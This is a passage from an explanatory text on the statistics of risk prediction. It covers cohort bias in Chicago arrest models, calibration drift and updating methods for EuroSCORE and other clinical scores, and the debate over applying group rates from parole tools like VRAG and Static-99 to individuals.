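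| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 | 0.841 |
| Black | 0.210 | 0.315 | 0.658 |
| Latino | 0.427 | −0.061 | 0.075 |
| Caregiver a first-generation immigrant | −0.498 | 0.453 | 0.001 |
| Caregiver a second-generation immigrant | −0.679 | −0.329 | 0.206 |
| Family received welfare | 0.209 | −0.112 | 0.074 |
| Caregiver divorced, separated or widowed | −0.097 | 0.453 | 0.002 |
| Caregiver cohabiting | 0.184 | 0.164 | 0.890 |
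| Caregiver single | 0.162 | 0.675 | 0.007 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.881 |

Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver lowered the predicted risk in the older cohort and raised it in the younger one. Correcting the old model's intercept would not fix this, because subtracting 0.926 from everyone's log-odds multiplies everyone's odds by 0.40 and leaves their ranking the same. The old model would still rank young people with such caregivers below otherwise similar people, while the new weights rank them above.

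Three of the ten factor weights differ with a p-value below 0.01. If no weight had changed, we would expect 0.1 such differences on average. This is better evidence of a relation shift than the comparison of rankings, because the p-values account for sampling noise. But the table is a poor basis for a theory about immigrant families, because Montana and colleagues warn that which weights shift can depend on the other factors in the model.

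The weight for low self-control hardly changed, since it raised the odds of arrest by about the same factor in both cohorts. Yet Robert Sampson, a Harvard sociologist who co-wrote the study, uses self-control as an example of a factor whose meaning changed. In *Marked by Time*, his book on the Chicago cohorts, he reports that people with high self-control in the 1980s cohort had the same arrest rates at age 20 as people with low self-control in the 1990s cohort. According to the table, this mostly reflects a change in the general level of arrests.

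### Race, prior arrests and drug policing

Montana and colleagues checked whether one racial or ethnic group accounted for the overprediction. The table gives the slopes for each group.

| Group | People | Simple model, older | Simple model, younger | Full model, older | Full model, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and other | 242 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Black | 386 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
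| Latino | 424 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 0.62 |

Both models overpredicted arrests in every group, so Montana and colleagues treat cohort bias as distinct from racial bias, though the two could interact. Under the simple model, a predicted risk of 40% corresponded to an actual risk of about 24% for Black participants and 18% for white and other participants. If that difference is real, lowering everyone's predictions by the same proportion would leave them too low for Black participants compared with the other groups. But the younger cohort had only about 350 people across all three groups, so these differences are uncertain.

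Including earlier arrests in the models helped somewhat. When Montana and colleagues added arrests at age 17 or 18 and predicted arrests from 19 to 24, the slopes in the younger cohort were 0.60 for the simple model and 0.74 for the full one. The simple model still overpredicted by about 67% and the full one by about 35%. Results were similar when they used arrests from 17 to 21 to predict arrests over the next three years, a setup closer to how courts use such tools.

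They also found overprediction among people whose self-control was more than two standard deviations worse than average. This adds little evidence, because only about 24 of the 1,057 people would be in that group if self-control were normally distributed.

Another possibility is that the police changed more than young people did. Sampson (2026) reports in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap*, an essay for Vital City, that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020. Leaving out drug arrests barely changed the study's results. This doesn't rule out changes in policing, since Sampson also reports that disorder arrests fell by nearly 100%. An earlier analysis of the same data, cited by Montana and colleagues, found that changes in behaviour and in enforcement contributed about equally to the difference in arrests between cohorts.

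The models may also have omitted some relevant fact about the children. Montana and colleagues think this unlikely, given how many factors they included and how large the error was. But Sampson lists a sharp fall in lead exposure among the ways the younger children were luckier, and lead exposure differs from child to child. If lead exposure explains part of the gap, some of the apparent relation shift is a case-mix shift in a factor the models omitted. As Montana and colleagues note, this would hardly help a court, because real tools generally use far fewer factors than their study did.

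### From Chicago children to released prisoners

The study predicts arrest among people in general, most of whom have no prison record, and its main models leave out criminal history, so it doesn't show that a parole score would overpredict by 56% or 89%. Montana and colleagues call for the same test on people with arrests or convictions.

Neil and colleagues give some reason to expect a smaller change among prisoners. They sorted the 1,057 people into three groups by their arrests at each age.

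| Group | Expected arrests a year at age 19 | Share of older cohort | Share of younger cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | almost none | 74% | 88% |
| Medium | 0.35 | 21% | 8.6% |
| High | 1.44 | 4.9% | 3.7% |

Most of the change came from the medium group, which shrank by more than half. The high group, which probably resembles a prison population most, shrank much less, and its decrease could be due to chance. But after Neil and colleagues adjusted for five background factors, the older cohort had 2.3 times the odds of being in the high group instead of the low one, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The number of arrests per person in the high group also differed between cohorts. The high group's smaller decrease fits the steadier results from prisons, but it doesn't mean that prison scores are free of cohort bias.

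The study also covers only one historical change in one city. Major types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds from the 1990s, and many of these declines have since levelled off or reversed. A model built on the younger cohort could underpredict arrests among people born later.

### Responses and remedies

Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) published a comment on the study in the same journal. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) had already drawn lessons from criminal justice for other fields adopting machine learning in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, and argued that economists and other social scientists can help improve the tools used to build algorithms. Montana and colleagues don't want to abandon risk scores either. They point out that the alternative is human judgement, and that judges may have cohort bias too.

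Sampson has since described the overprediction more cautiously. In 2023, Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models* quoted him as saying it was "up to nearly 90 percent", which is the simple model's figure. In his 2026 essay he says "more than 50%", which is true of both models. He also describes a "character trap" there, in which someone with an inflated score can be denied bail, a job or a flat, and this can push them towards the behaviour that the score predicted. The Chicago study didn't test this, since nobody used its scores to make decisions.

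Montana and colleagues propose three remedies. One is to measure the social forces that affect a whole cohort and include them in the model. They tried adding census data on participants' neighbourhoods at three ages, but this didn't reduce the bias. A measure that is the same for everyone in a cohort, such as the city's murder rate in a given year, would be even harder to use, because with so few cohorts a model can't separate its effect from everything else that changed at the same time.

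Montana and colleagues' second proposal is to give recent cases more weight when building a model. If the weight halved every five years, for example, a ten-year-old case would count a quarter as much as a new one. The model would follow social change more closely, but it would be noisier because its effective sample size would be smaller. They say the exact method still needs testing.

The simplest remedy is to update scores more often. New York City did not update its 2003 pretrial tool until 2020. Sampson calls updating a minimum and argues that models must also allow for changes in how risk factors predict behaviour. Outcomes take years to observe, so even a score rebuilt every year would be based on people at least eight years older than the 17-year-olds it is meant for.

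## Ageing clinical scores and how they are updated

Heart surgeons can check a risk score much sooner than people who predict arrests, because most of the deaths they want to predict happen within weeks of the operation. Yet one of their most widely used scores became badly outdated in about fifteen years. It still ranked patients well, but its predicted risks moved steadily away from the observed death rates, a problem statisticians call *calibration drift*.

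### EuroSCORE and better heart surgery

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's chance of dying after heart surgery from facts such as age, kidney function and the urgency of the operation. It is based on patients who had surgery by the end of 1995. It has an additive version, which a doctor can total by hand, and a logistic version, which uses a formula to turn the weights into a probability. *EuroSCORE II* (Nashef, Roques and colleagues, 2012) applied both versions to 22,381 patients who had surgery at 154 hospitals in 43 countries between May and July 2010.

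| Version | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Expected/observed ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5.8% | 3.9% | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| Logistic | 7.6% | 3.9% | 1.9 | 0.79 |

The death rate in the 1995 data was 4.6%, only slightly higher than in 2010, but the patients of 2010 were older and had more lung, kidney and artery disease. Nashef and colleagues conclude that, allowing for this, mortality had fallen by nearly half. The additive version suggests a fall of only about a third. The hospitals in the 2010 study had volunteered and may have been better than average, which would exaggerate the improvement under either version.

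*Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2012) tracked the drift across 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The expected/observed ratio rose from about 1.3 to 2.7, but the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. The rise in predicted risk correctly reflected a riskier case mix, but the predictions were still based on the death rates of 1995. By the end of the period, the average patient was nearly three years older, and simple bypass operations had fallen from 67.5% to 51.2% of the total.

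The error was even larger for older patients. According to *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers a complete national series from 2002 to 2016, the average logistic EuroSCORE for people in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6%, while their hospital death rate fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. A surgeon who quoted the score to these patients in 2016 would have given them an average risk three and a half times the actual death rate, and some might have refused an operation they needed.

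### Did the weights change too?

Most of the drift was in the general level of risk, but some weights also changed. When Nashef and colleagues looked at age on its own, each year over 60 added 0.049 to the log-odds of death, down from more than 0.06 in the 1995 data. An 80-year-old's odds of dying were therefore about 2.6 times those of a 60-year-old, compared with at least 3.3 times before.

The evidence is clearer for heart failure patients in Ontario, because researchers tested the level of risk and the weights separately. They used an 11-item score for death within a year to compare 7,549 patients admitted between 1999 and 2001 with 7,308 admitted in 2004 and 2005. For patients with the same score, the odds of death were 11% lower in the later period. The overall effect of the score was almost identical in both periods. Only the weight for cirrhosis changed significantly, and even if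 no weights had changed, 11 tests at the 5% level would have a 43% chance of producing at least one such result.

Mortality varied more between hospitals than between periods. An average patient's risk of dying within a year ranged from about 17% to 29% across the middle 95% of the 90 hospitals. At a risk of 22%, an 11% fall in the odds lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points. So when a five-year-old score fails at a new hospital, the cause may be the change of hospital rather than the score's age.

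### The replacement and its own errors

Nashef and colleagues used the 2010 data to build a new score, EuroSCORE II. They added insulin-treated diabetes, replaced a crude kidney measure with a better one, and distinguished operations by size, since the old score gave a single valve replacement the same risk as a double replacement with three bypasses. They dropped one complication because it occurred only twice in the data. In the random quarter of patients used for testing, the new score predicted 3.95% mortality, and actual mortality was 4.18%. Its AUC was 0.81, not significantly better than the old score's 0.79. The test and development patients all had surgery in the same 12 weeks, so this test couldn't show how the score would age.

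Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tested the score on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. Its average AUC was 0.86, better than at development, but it overpredicted deaths in every quarter, with ratios of predicted to observed deaths from 1.05 to 2.0. They found no substantial change in performance over the seven years, so in the Netherlands the score overpredicted deaths almost from the start. Elsewhere it sometimes underpredicted them, as in a study they cite of patients in their eighties.

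The definition of death also matters. EuroSCORE II predicts death in the hospital that performed the operation. In hospitals that could also supply 30-day data, 4.0% of patients died in hospital, but 4.6% died either there or within 30 days. The score would therefore underpredict deaths under the broader definition even if nothing had drifted. This complicates the comparison in *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120 day mortality after coronary artery bypass grafting* (2026), which refitted the score on 45,016 Dutch bypass operations and tested it on 16,374 Swedish ones. The refitted score was better calibrated than the original, which, according to a summary on the surgeons' website CTSNet, tended to underpredict for high-risk patients. Some of that underprediction is to be expected, because the original score was designed to predict deaths in hospital rather than deaths over four months.

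The EuroSCORE project says on its website that the model "again needs recalibration" and asks hospitals to contribute data for a third version. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* describes EuroSCORE 3 as recently developed.

### How typical is EuroSCORE?

Other clinical models often behave the same way. In the review by Guo and colleagues, calibration worsened far more often than discrimination. The three studies that found worse discrimination all used data from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and at least two of them concerned a new record-keeping system. Discrimination worsened there because the hospital had started recording the items differently, not because the patients' risks had changed. Clinicians fixed this by grouping the old and new items that meant the same thing. An automatic mapping of the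 codes did not work.

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern at two German hospitals. They built models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on older records and tested them on records up to 2021. The AUCs didn't change significantly, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. The shifts made no detectable difference to the value of the decisions the models supported. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus, a health software company, and were testing their own models, so an outside replication would be useful.

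A score can also rank people much less well when it is applied to a very different group. The preprint *Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* (Gulati, Brazil and colleagues, 2021) applied 63 models to people in four large trials. The median AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.63. The preprint attributes about half the loss to a narrower case mix in the trials and half to faults in the models. The median calibration slope was 0.62, so the predictions were much too extreme. The study tested the models on new populations as well as later ones, and overfitting during development could also explain part of the low slope.

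A badly calibrated score can lead to worse treatment decisions than using no score. Gulati and colleagues also compared the models with two simple rules, treating everyone and treating nobody. With a treatment threshold at half the outcome rate, 41 of 62 model-and-trial pairs did worse than treating everyone. At twice the outcome rate, 31 of 62 did worse than treating nobody.

### The updating ladder

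Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, review the ways to update a score, from changing one number to rebuilding it continuously. All of them start from the log-odds that the old score gives a patient, which we can call L:

L = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here a is the intercept, the x's are the patient's items and the b's are their weights.

| Step | What it repairs | Can it alter the ranking? | Data needed |
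|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | Base-rate shift, or any change that multiplies everyone's odds by the same number | No | About 100 outcomes for a margin of 20% |
| New intercept and slope | Also predictions that are too extreme or too cautious | No, unless the slope is negative | Several hundred outcomes |
| New weights | Relation shift in the existing items | Yes | Many outcomes for every weight |
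| New or dropped items | Relation shift due to something the score left out | Yes | More still, with the new item recorded for everyone |
| Continuous updating | Gradual change in the level or the weights | Yes, if the weights move | A steady supply of outcomes |

**Changing the intercept** adds one number, the calibration intercept d, to everyone's log-odds:

new log-odds = L + d

For the logistic EuroSCORE in 2010, this would mean roughly halving every patient's predicted odds of death. A risk of 10% would become about 5%, and one of 40% about 25%.

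**Changing the slope** as well multiplies the old log-odds by a number, s:

new log-odds = d + s × L

Gulati and colleagues found a median slope of 0.62. Correcting for that slope shrinks the predicted differences between patients. If the old score gave one patient a risk of 2% and another a risk of 20%, the second patient's predicted odds were about 12 times the first's before the correction and are about five times the first's after it. Estimating a slope takes more data than estimating an intercept, as the sample-size calculation for the covid-19 model showed.

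**Refitting the weights** can change who ranks above whom. Researchers may re-estimate only the weights that differ clearly in the new data:

new log-odds = d + s × L + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

Each c corrects one item's weight and stays at zero if that weight still fits. Alternatively, researchers can keep the list of items and re-estimate every weight. Changing the weights can change which patients rank as higher risk. Suppose a 75-year-old has no other illness, and a 60-year-old has a condition that adds 0.80 to the log-odds. If each year over 60 adds 0.06, the older patient is at higher risk, because 15 years add 0.90. Lowering the weight to 0.049 per year reduces that total to 0.74 and reverses the order.

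EuroSCORE II gives an idea of how much data it takes to estimate a score's weights. Nashef and colleagues estimated 29 weights from about 640 deaths, and seven of them still had 95% intervals that included zero. The weight for chronic lung disease, for example, was 0.19, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.43. With fewer deaths, researchers can move the new weights partway towards the old ones, a method called shrinkage.

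**Adding or dropping items** builds a partly new score:

new log-odds = a′ + b₁′x₁ + … + bₘ′xₘ

The new list has m items, some of which may not have been in the old score. Researchers can add an item only if hospitals already record it. Nashef and colleagues wanted to try a blood marker of heart strain, but only 7.3% of their patients had a result for it.

**Continuous updating** usually relies on Bayes' rule. The current weights, with their uncertainty, serve as the starting belief, and each new patient's outcome shifts them slightly:

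new belief about the weights ∝ old belief × probability of the new outcome given the weights

Without a correction, the belief would become so firm that new patients would hardly change it. Researchers therefore divide the variance of the old belief by a *forgetting factor* slightly below 1 before each update, which makes that belief less certain and gradually reduces the influence of older patients. A more elaborate version runs several models and gives more weight to those that have predicted best recently, so items can enter or leave the score over time.

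### What each step achieved in practice

Gulati and colleagues found that a new intercept cut the average calibration error by a median of 57%, and a new intercept and slope cut it by 97%. Re-estimating all the weights brought no further improvement, even though they appear to have measured these gains on the same people whose data they used for updating, which should favour the most flexible method. More than a fifth of the refitted models still risked doing harm at the more extreme treatment thresholds.

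Siregar, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Prediction by Dynamic Modeling*, updated the logistic EuroSCORE in six ways, using one or three years of Dutch data, and tested the updates on patients from the following year. All six corrected the general level of risk and differed little in slope or ranking. But in small groups, such as patients having only an aortic valve replaced, extensive updating on one year of data gave worse predictions than the original score. Siregar and colleagues recommend several years of data or a Bayesian method for such groups.

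Continuous updating did better in Manchester. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, in *Comparing Predictive Performance of Time Invariant and Time Variant Clinical Prediction Models*, used heart operations at Wythenshawe hospital. They built models on 3,021 patients from 2009 to 2011, of whom 92 died, and tested them on 7,749 patients from 2012 to June 2019. They compared four approaches:

- a fixed logistic model;
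- the same model, recalibrated at the start of each year;
- a model whose intercept followed a straight-line trend estimated from 2009 to 2011;
- a Bayesian model updated after every patient.

The Bayesian model had the best AUC over the whole test period, 0.778, and the most stable calibration. The yearly recalibrated model was nearly as well calibrated, and both were better calibrated than the fixed model. The straight-line trend did worst, with an AUC of 0.686 and predicted odds about twice what they should have been, evidently because the trend in three years of data did not hold over the next seven and a half.

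The Bayesian model's advantage in ranking is harder to interpret because it has two possible explanations. The first is that the model followed real changes in the weights. It could have done so because its forgetting factor was 0.9997, which halved a patient's influence after about 2,300 more operations, or a little over two years at this hospital. The second is that it corrected noisy weights as more patients arrived, which could have improved its ranking even if nothing had changed since 2009. The fixed model had only a handful of deaths for each weight, and recalibration left its noisy weights in place. A model refitted every year on all the data so far would have helped to separate the two explanations. The comparison also covers only one hospital, and Guo and colleagues report that Bayesian updating did no better than simple recalibration in several other studies.

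Jenkins and colleagues conclude from the Manchester data that recalibration is probably enough where a hospital lacks the systems for continuous updating. That is reasonable for decisions that depend on the level of risk, but recalibration can't fix a score that ranks patients badly.

### Updating on a schedule or on an alarm

The quickest signals that a score is ageing come from its items and the values it produces. In one case that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite, a sepsis model's alerts more than doubled during the covid-19 pandemic, and the hospital switched the model off.

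To check the predictions themselves, a hospital needs outcomes. It can keep a running total of observed minus expected deaths. For a patient with a predicted risk of 4%, a death adds 0.96 and survival subtracts 0.04. The total should fluctuate around zero if the score is right and drift downwards if it overpredicts. An alarm goes off when the total is further from zero than chance would normally explain.

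Suppose a hospital does 1,000 operations a year with a predicted risk of 4% each, and the true risk falls to 3%. After a year the total should be about −10. If the score were still right, the total would have a standard deviation of 6.2, so −10 would not be very surprising. An alarm set at two standard deviations would typically take about a year and a half to go off. In a registry the size of the Dutch one, with about 3,700 operations a quarter, the total should be about −37 after one quarter, more than three standard deviations from zero.

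A stricter alarm threshold takes longer to detect a real change, but a looser one causes too many false alarms. A registry that tests each quarter separately at the 5% level has a 76% chance of at least one false alarm in seven years. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the chance is about 7%.

The Dutch results show how misleading one quarter can be. The ratio of predicted to observed deaths averaged roughly 1.35, with about 100 deaths a quarter. At those numbers, chance alone would spread 28 quarterly ratios from about 1.1 to 1.65. The actual range was 1.05 to 2.0, so chance could account for much of the variation. A registry that halved all its predictions after seeing the ratio of 2.0 would probably have underpredicted deaths by about a third in the next quarter.

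Updating a score in response to chance variation is *chasing noise*, and a fixed schedule doesn't prevent it. Suppose a hospital has 40 deaths a year and recalibrates its intercept every year, while its patients' true risk falls by 8% a year, close to the drift of EuroSCORE in England and Wales. Using more years of data for each recalibration would reduce the chance error, but the correction would lag further behind the true risk.

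| Data used for each update | Typical chance error | Error from old data | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 15% | 8% | 17% |
| Last two years | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| Last three years | 9% | 16% | 18% |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Two years is slightly better than one or three here. For a registry with 1,000 deaths a year, the latest year alone would be best, with a combined error of about 9%, compared with 16% for three years. If the true risk were steady, more data would always be better. Refitting all the weights would need a longer window than recalibrating the intercept, because there are more numbers to estimate.

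Scheduled updates work well for slow drift and give users time to prepare, while alarms are better for sudden changes, such as a new record-keeping system, that can't wait for the next review. A hospital can combine the two by checking the score on a schedule and changing it only when the evidence justifies it. Guo and colleagues describe a procedure like this, developed by Davis and colleagues, that compares no update, recalibration and refitting on recent data. It chooses the simplest option whose performance is statistically indistinguishable from that of the more complex ones. In the German data, where calibration shifted without affecting decisions, a hospital could reasonably have left the models alone.

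### What a new version does to comparisons

Every update makes old and new scores harder to compare. For example, QRISK, a score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, is updated every year. Jenkins and colleagues point out in their review that an update can make a patient's calculated risk jump, though nothing about the patient has changed. Doctors consider statins for patients whose risk exceeds 10%, so an update could move someone at 9.8% over the threshold.

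The problem also affects hospitals, because health services use EuroSCORE to judge the quality of surgery. In 2010, the ratio of expected to observed deaths averaged 1.9 under the old logistic version. A hospital whose patients died one and a half times as often as similar patients elsewhere would still have had a ratio of about 1.3, and would have looked better than expected for as long as the old score was used. Switching to EuroSCORE II would have lowered an average hospital's ratio to about 1 without any change in its surgery.

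Researchers can avoid this break by scoring past cases with the new version, as Hoffman did when he applied the 1981 Salient Factor Score to people released from prison in the early 1970s. This works only if the old files contain the new items. Otherwise, hospitals can calculate both versions for a year and publish the difference. How a score is updated may matter less than whether it is updated, since Siregar and colleagues found that the choice of method had little effect on hospital comparisons across all heart surgery.

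### When doctors act on the score

Using a score can also change the risks it predicts, because doctors use scores to decide whom to treat, and effective treatment prevents some of the predicted outcomes.

A risk score can look useless in later data because doctors used it to treat patients effectively. Suppose a score correctly gives 500 patients a 20% risk of a heart attack and another 500 a 5% risk. Doctors treat everyone above 10% with a drug that prevents three-quarters of heart attacks, so the high-risk group's rate falls to 5%. The score predicted 125 heart attacks and 50 occur, giving an expected/observed ratio of 2.5. The AUC is 0.5 because the two groups now have the same rate.

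Refitting the model on these 1,000 patients would be dangerous, because the new model would predict a 5% risk for both groups. In the next cohort nobody would exceed the 10% threshold, so doctors would stop prescribing the drug, and the high-risk group would have 100 heart attacks instead of 25. The next refit would show that these patients are at high risk, and the cycle could start again. Updating only the intercept wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would lower everyone's predicted risk, including that of the low-risk patients whose predictions were right.

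Some scores have the opposite effect and make their own predictions look correct. If a false sepsis alert leads a doctor to record a diagnosis of sepsis, the alert is counted as correct, and a model refitted on that data learns to repeat the mistake.

Whether a treated patient's lower risk counts as an error depends on the question. A surgeon discussing an operation wants the risk under today's care, so EuroSCORE should reflect better surgery. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug wants the risk without that drug. For the second purpose, researchers can record who was treated and include treatment as an item:

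log-odds = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + t × treated

The researchers then set "treated" to zero when predicting for a new patient. This fails in the heart attack example because every high-risk patient was treated and no low-risk patient was. The data therefore can't separate the effect of the drug from the effect of being at high risk. The researchers would need some untreated high-risk patients, or an estimate of the drug's effect from a trial. If a trial had shown that the drug prevents three-quarters of heart attacks, they could divide the observed 5% by 0.25 to recover the original 20%.

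Another option is to hide the score from doctors for a random tenth of patients and use that group for monitoring. This gives clean data but can harm patients. If the doctors treated none of the 50 high-risk patients in that group, about 10 would have heart attacks instead of 2 or 3. Hiding the score is easier to defend while nobody knows whether it helps, and a trial comparing outcomes with and without the score could settle that directly.

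Data from before doctors began using the score also help. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues describe, refitting a model on all available data protected it from feedback better than refitting it on recent data alone. This conflicts with the usual remedy for drift, giving recent patients more weight, because the score has influenced those patients' care the most.

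## From a group's rate to one new person

The tests described so far compare a score with the outcomes of hundreds or thousands of people, but a parole board or a surgeon has to decide about one. When they give that person the rate observed in his score band, they rely on an argument with four premises:

1. In past cohorts, a known share of the people in this band had the outcome, say 35%.
2. This person is in the band.
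3. He belongs to a population that resembles those cohorts in the ways that matter.
4. Nothing else the assessor knows about him changes the risk.

The conclusion is that 35% is a reasonable probability for him. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) calls such a figure an *individualized* risk, meaning the average risk of people who share his score. His *individual* risk would reflect everything about him, and no score sheet can supply it. The argument can therefore be sound even though people in the same band differ in their individual risk.

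### The rate and the band

The 35% comes from the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a 12-item tool that sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Of the 116 people in category 5, 35% committed another violent offence, with a 95% interval of 27% to 44%. The rates for the top and bottom categories are less certain because those groups are small. All nine people in the top category reoffended and none of the 11 in the bottom one did, but that isn't enough evidence to give the next person a risk of 100% or 0%.

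Raters can also put someone in the wrong band. In *Testing the Static-99R as a Global Screen* (Sandbukt, Skardhamar and colleagues, 2020), two trained raters scored the same 20 Norwegian prisoners. They agreed closely on the total scores but only moderately on the risk level, because a one-point difference can move someone into a different band.

Imrey and Dawid argue that such errors matter less than they seem to. The raters who scored the development cohort made mistakes too, so the 35% is already the rate among people whom fallible raters placed in the category. This argument holds only if today's raters make similar mistakes about as often, which may not be true if a hurried clerk does the rating instead of a trained researcher.

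### One man in two groups

The third premise assumes there is one population to compare him with, but there are usually several with different rates. Choosing between them is the *reference-class problem*. In the two invented samples used earlier to explain Static-99R's norms, 9% of the men who scored 4 in sample A reoffended, compared with 18% in sample B. Suppose sample A is every man released in one province, and sample B is the men whom officials there picked for intensive treatment. A man who scores 4 and has just finished the treatment belongs to both groups. Both rates are correct, and the assessor can't determine from his score which to use.

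The narrower group is usually the better choice because it uses more of what the assessor knows. The better estimate here is therefore 18%, provided officials still pick men for treatment in the same way. But narrowing the group further soon leaves too few men to estimate a rate precisely. Suppose the man is also 63, and sample B has only eight men over 60 with his score. If one of the eight reoffended, the rate is 12.5%, with an interval of about 2% to 47%, which includes both of the original rates.

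Sometimes neither group is narrower than the other. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he has failed, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Suppose the first is 10%, the second is 40%, and students fail 20% of all exams. If Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty each multiply the odds of failing, his risk is about 23%. That figure depends on the assumption, and Dawid warns that it is far from obvious how to combine such information.

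A group can also be a poor match because of how researchers selected it. In *Predicting the Likelihood of Future Sexual Recidivism*, Sreenivasan, Garrick and colleagues (2007) studied 137 sexual offenders who left Californian prisons in 1989 and 1990, 31% of whom reoffended sexually within five years. People with scores of 2 and 3 on Static-99, the forerunner of Static-99R, reoffended more often than the tool's norms predicted, and those with scores of 4 and 6 less often. But the researchers used only files that were still active in 2002 because the person was in custody or on parole. Sreenivasan and colleagues acknowledge that this left out most of those who had stayed out of trouble. The 31% is a poor guide to the risk of someone leaving prison today, because nobody knows whether his file will still be active in 12 years.

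### The professor's broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If the professor's doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would still use the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but its effect is large and easy to verify. The same applies to a prisoner in a high-risk band who has been paralysed by a stroke.

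Dawid explains the logic using *exchangeability*. An assessor can treat people as exchangeable if he knows nothing that would lead him to expect the outcome in one of them more than in another. The group's rate is then a reasonable probability for each person, even if they differ in ways he doesn't know about. Once he learns that Karl is unusually bright, he can no longer use the overall failure rate as Karl's risk, though it is still correct for the group.

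Most reasons for overriding a score are much weaker than a broken leg. Suppose a parole examiner finds a prisoner hostile. Some people in the same band in earlier cohorts were hostile too, and the band's rate already includes their outcomes. The prisoner's hostility should change the estimate only if hostile people did worse than others in the band. In the three-band example, moving someone from the low band to the high band raises his estimated risk from 10% to 50%, which multiplies his odds by nine. An examiner who does this because of one interview gives his impression as much weight as the difference between the bands.

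Research on real overrides supports this caution. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo reported in 2012 that staff overrides in Ontario made a general risk tool less accurate, especially for people convicted of sexual offences. In the US federal probation system, Cohen and colleagues found in 2016 that officers' overrides nearly always raised the risk level and made predictions worse. Closer supervision may have prevented some offences by people whose risk level officers raised, which would make the overrides look worse than they were. True broken-leg cases are also too rare to affect these averages, so we can learn little about them from the averages. An agency could allow overrides for specific, verifiable facts, record the reason each time, and check the outcomes later.

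### Can one person's risk have a margin of error?

A different objection is that the figure for one person is too imprecise to use, however well he fits the group. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, ask how precisely tools built on groups can estimate risk in individual cases, given that they inform life-and-death decisions. In the article they were defending, they had calculated two 95% intervals for each VRAG category, using a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

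interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. For category 5, a p of 0.35 and an n of 116 give the interval of 27% to 44%. To get an interval for one person, they kept p at 0.35 and set n to 1, which gave 3% to 91%. They concluded that such margins made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

Imrey and Dawid show that this misuses the formula. The n is the number of people whose outcomes produced the rate, and one person can't produce a rate of 35%, only 0% or 100%. The result also doesn't measure how much people in the category differ. Suppose everyone in category 5 had a true risk of 35%, or suppose half had a risk of 5% and half a risk of 65%. Wilson's formula gives 3% to 91% in both cases, and about 35% would reoffend in both, so the follow-up data wouldn't distinguish them either. To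 estimate the spread of individual risks, researchers need further data or assumptions about how people in the category differ.

Hart and colleagues illustrated their method with a card game in which the player wins unless the card is a diamond. A quarter of the pack is diamonds, so the chance of winning is exactly 75%, and only the next card is uncertain. Yet for a single deal they put an interval of 12% to 99% around the 75%. Dawid points out that the success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%, so no interval describes it usefully.

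Hanson and Howard raised a similar objection in 2010. A person either reoffends or does not, so an interval for his outcome must include both possibilities unless his risk is extreme. They also noted that the criticism, if correct, would threaten the use of any empirically based risk procedure for any individual.

The dispute is easier to follow if we separate three kinds of uncertainty, shown here for category 5.

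| Uncertain quantity | What the data show | What would reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The category's rate | 27% to 44% | Following more people |
| The spread of risks within the category | Unknown | Recording more facts about each person |
| Whether this person reoffends | About 35% yes, 65% no | Better predictors, but only as far as chance allows |

Hart and colleagues also criticised the group rates. Because the intervals overlapped, they counted only three distinct levels of risk among the VRAG's nine categories and two among Static-99's seven. Imrey and Dawid fitted a curve through all the categories, which gave narrower intervals, and counted five levels for the VRAG and four for Static-99. The curve adds information by assuming that the log-odds rise by equal steps from one category to the next, and that assumption may not be quite right. Imrey and Dawid also note that two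 rates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, so Hart and colleagues' standard was stricter than it needed to be.

Hart and colleagues were right that nobody can say whether a particular person in category 5 will reoffend, but a board that stops using the tool faces the same uncertainty with less information. In a letter printed with the *Authors' reply*, critics argue that these tools are more valid than any other method, so avoiding them would lead to less accurate decisions. Imrey and Dawid add that a risk can matter even if the outcome is unpredictable. If someone had a 50% chance of attempting murder next week, we would at least consider taking precautions, even though the outcome would be as hard to predict as a coin toss.

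### When most "high-risk" people don't reoffend

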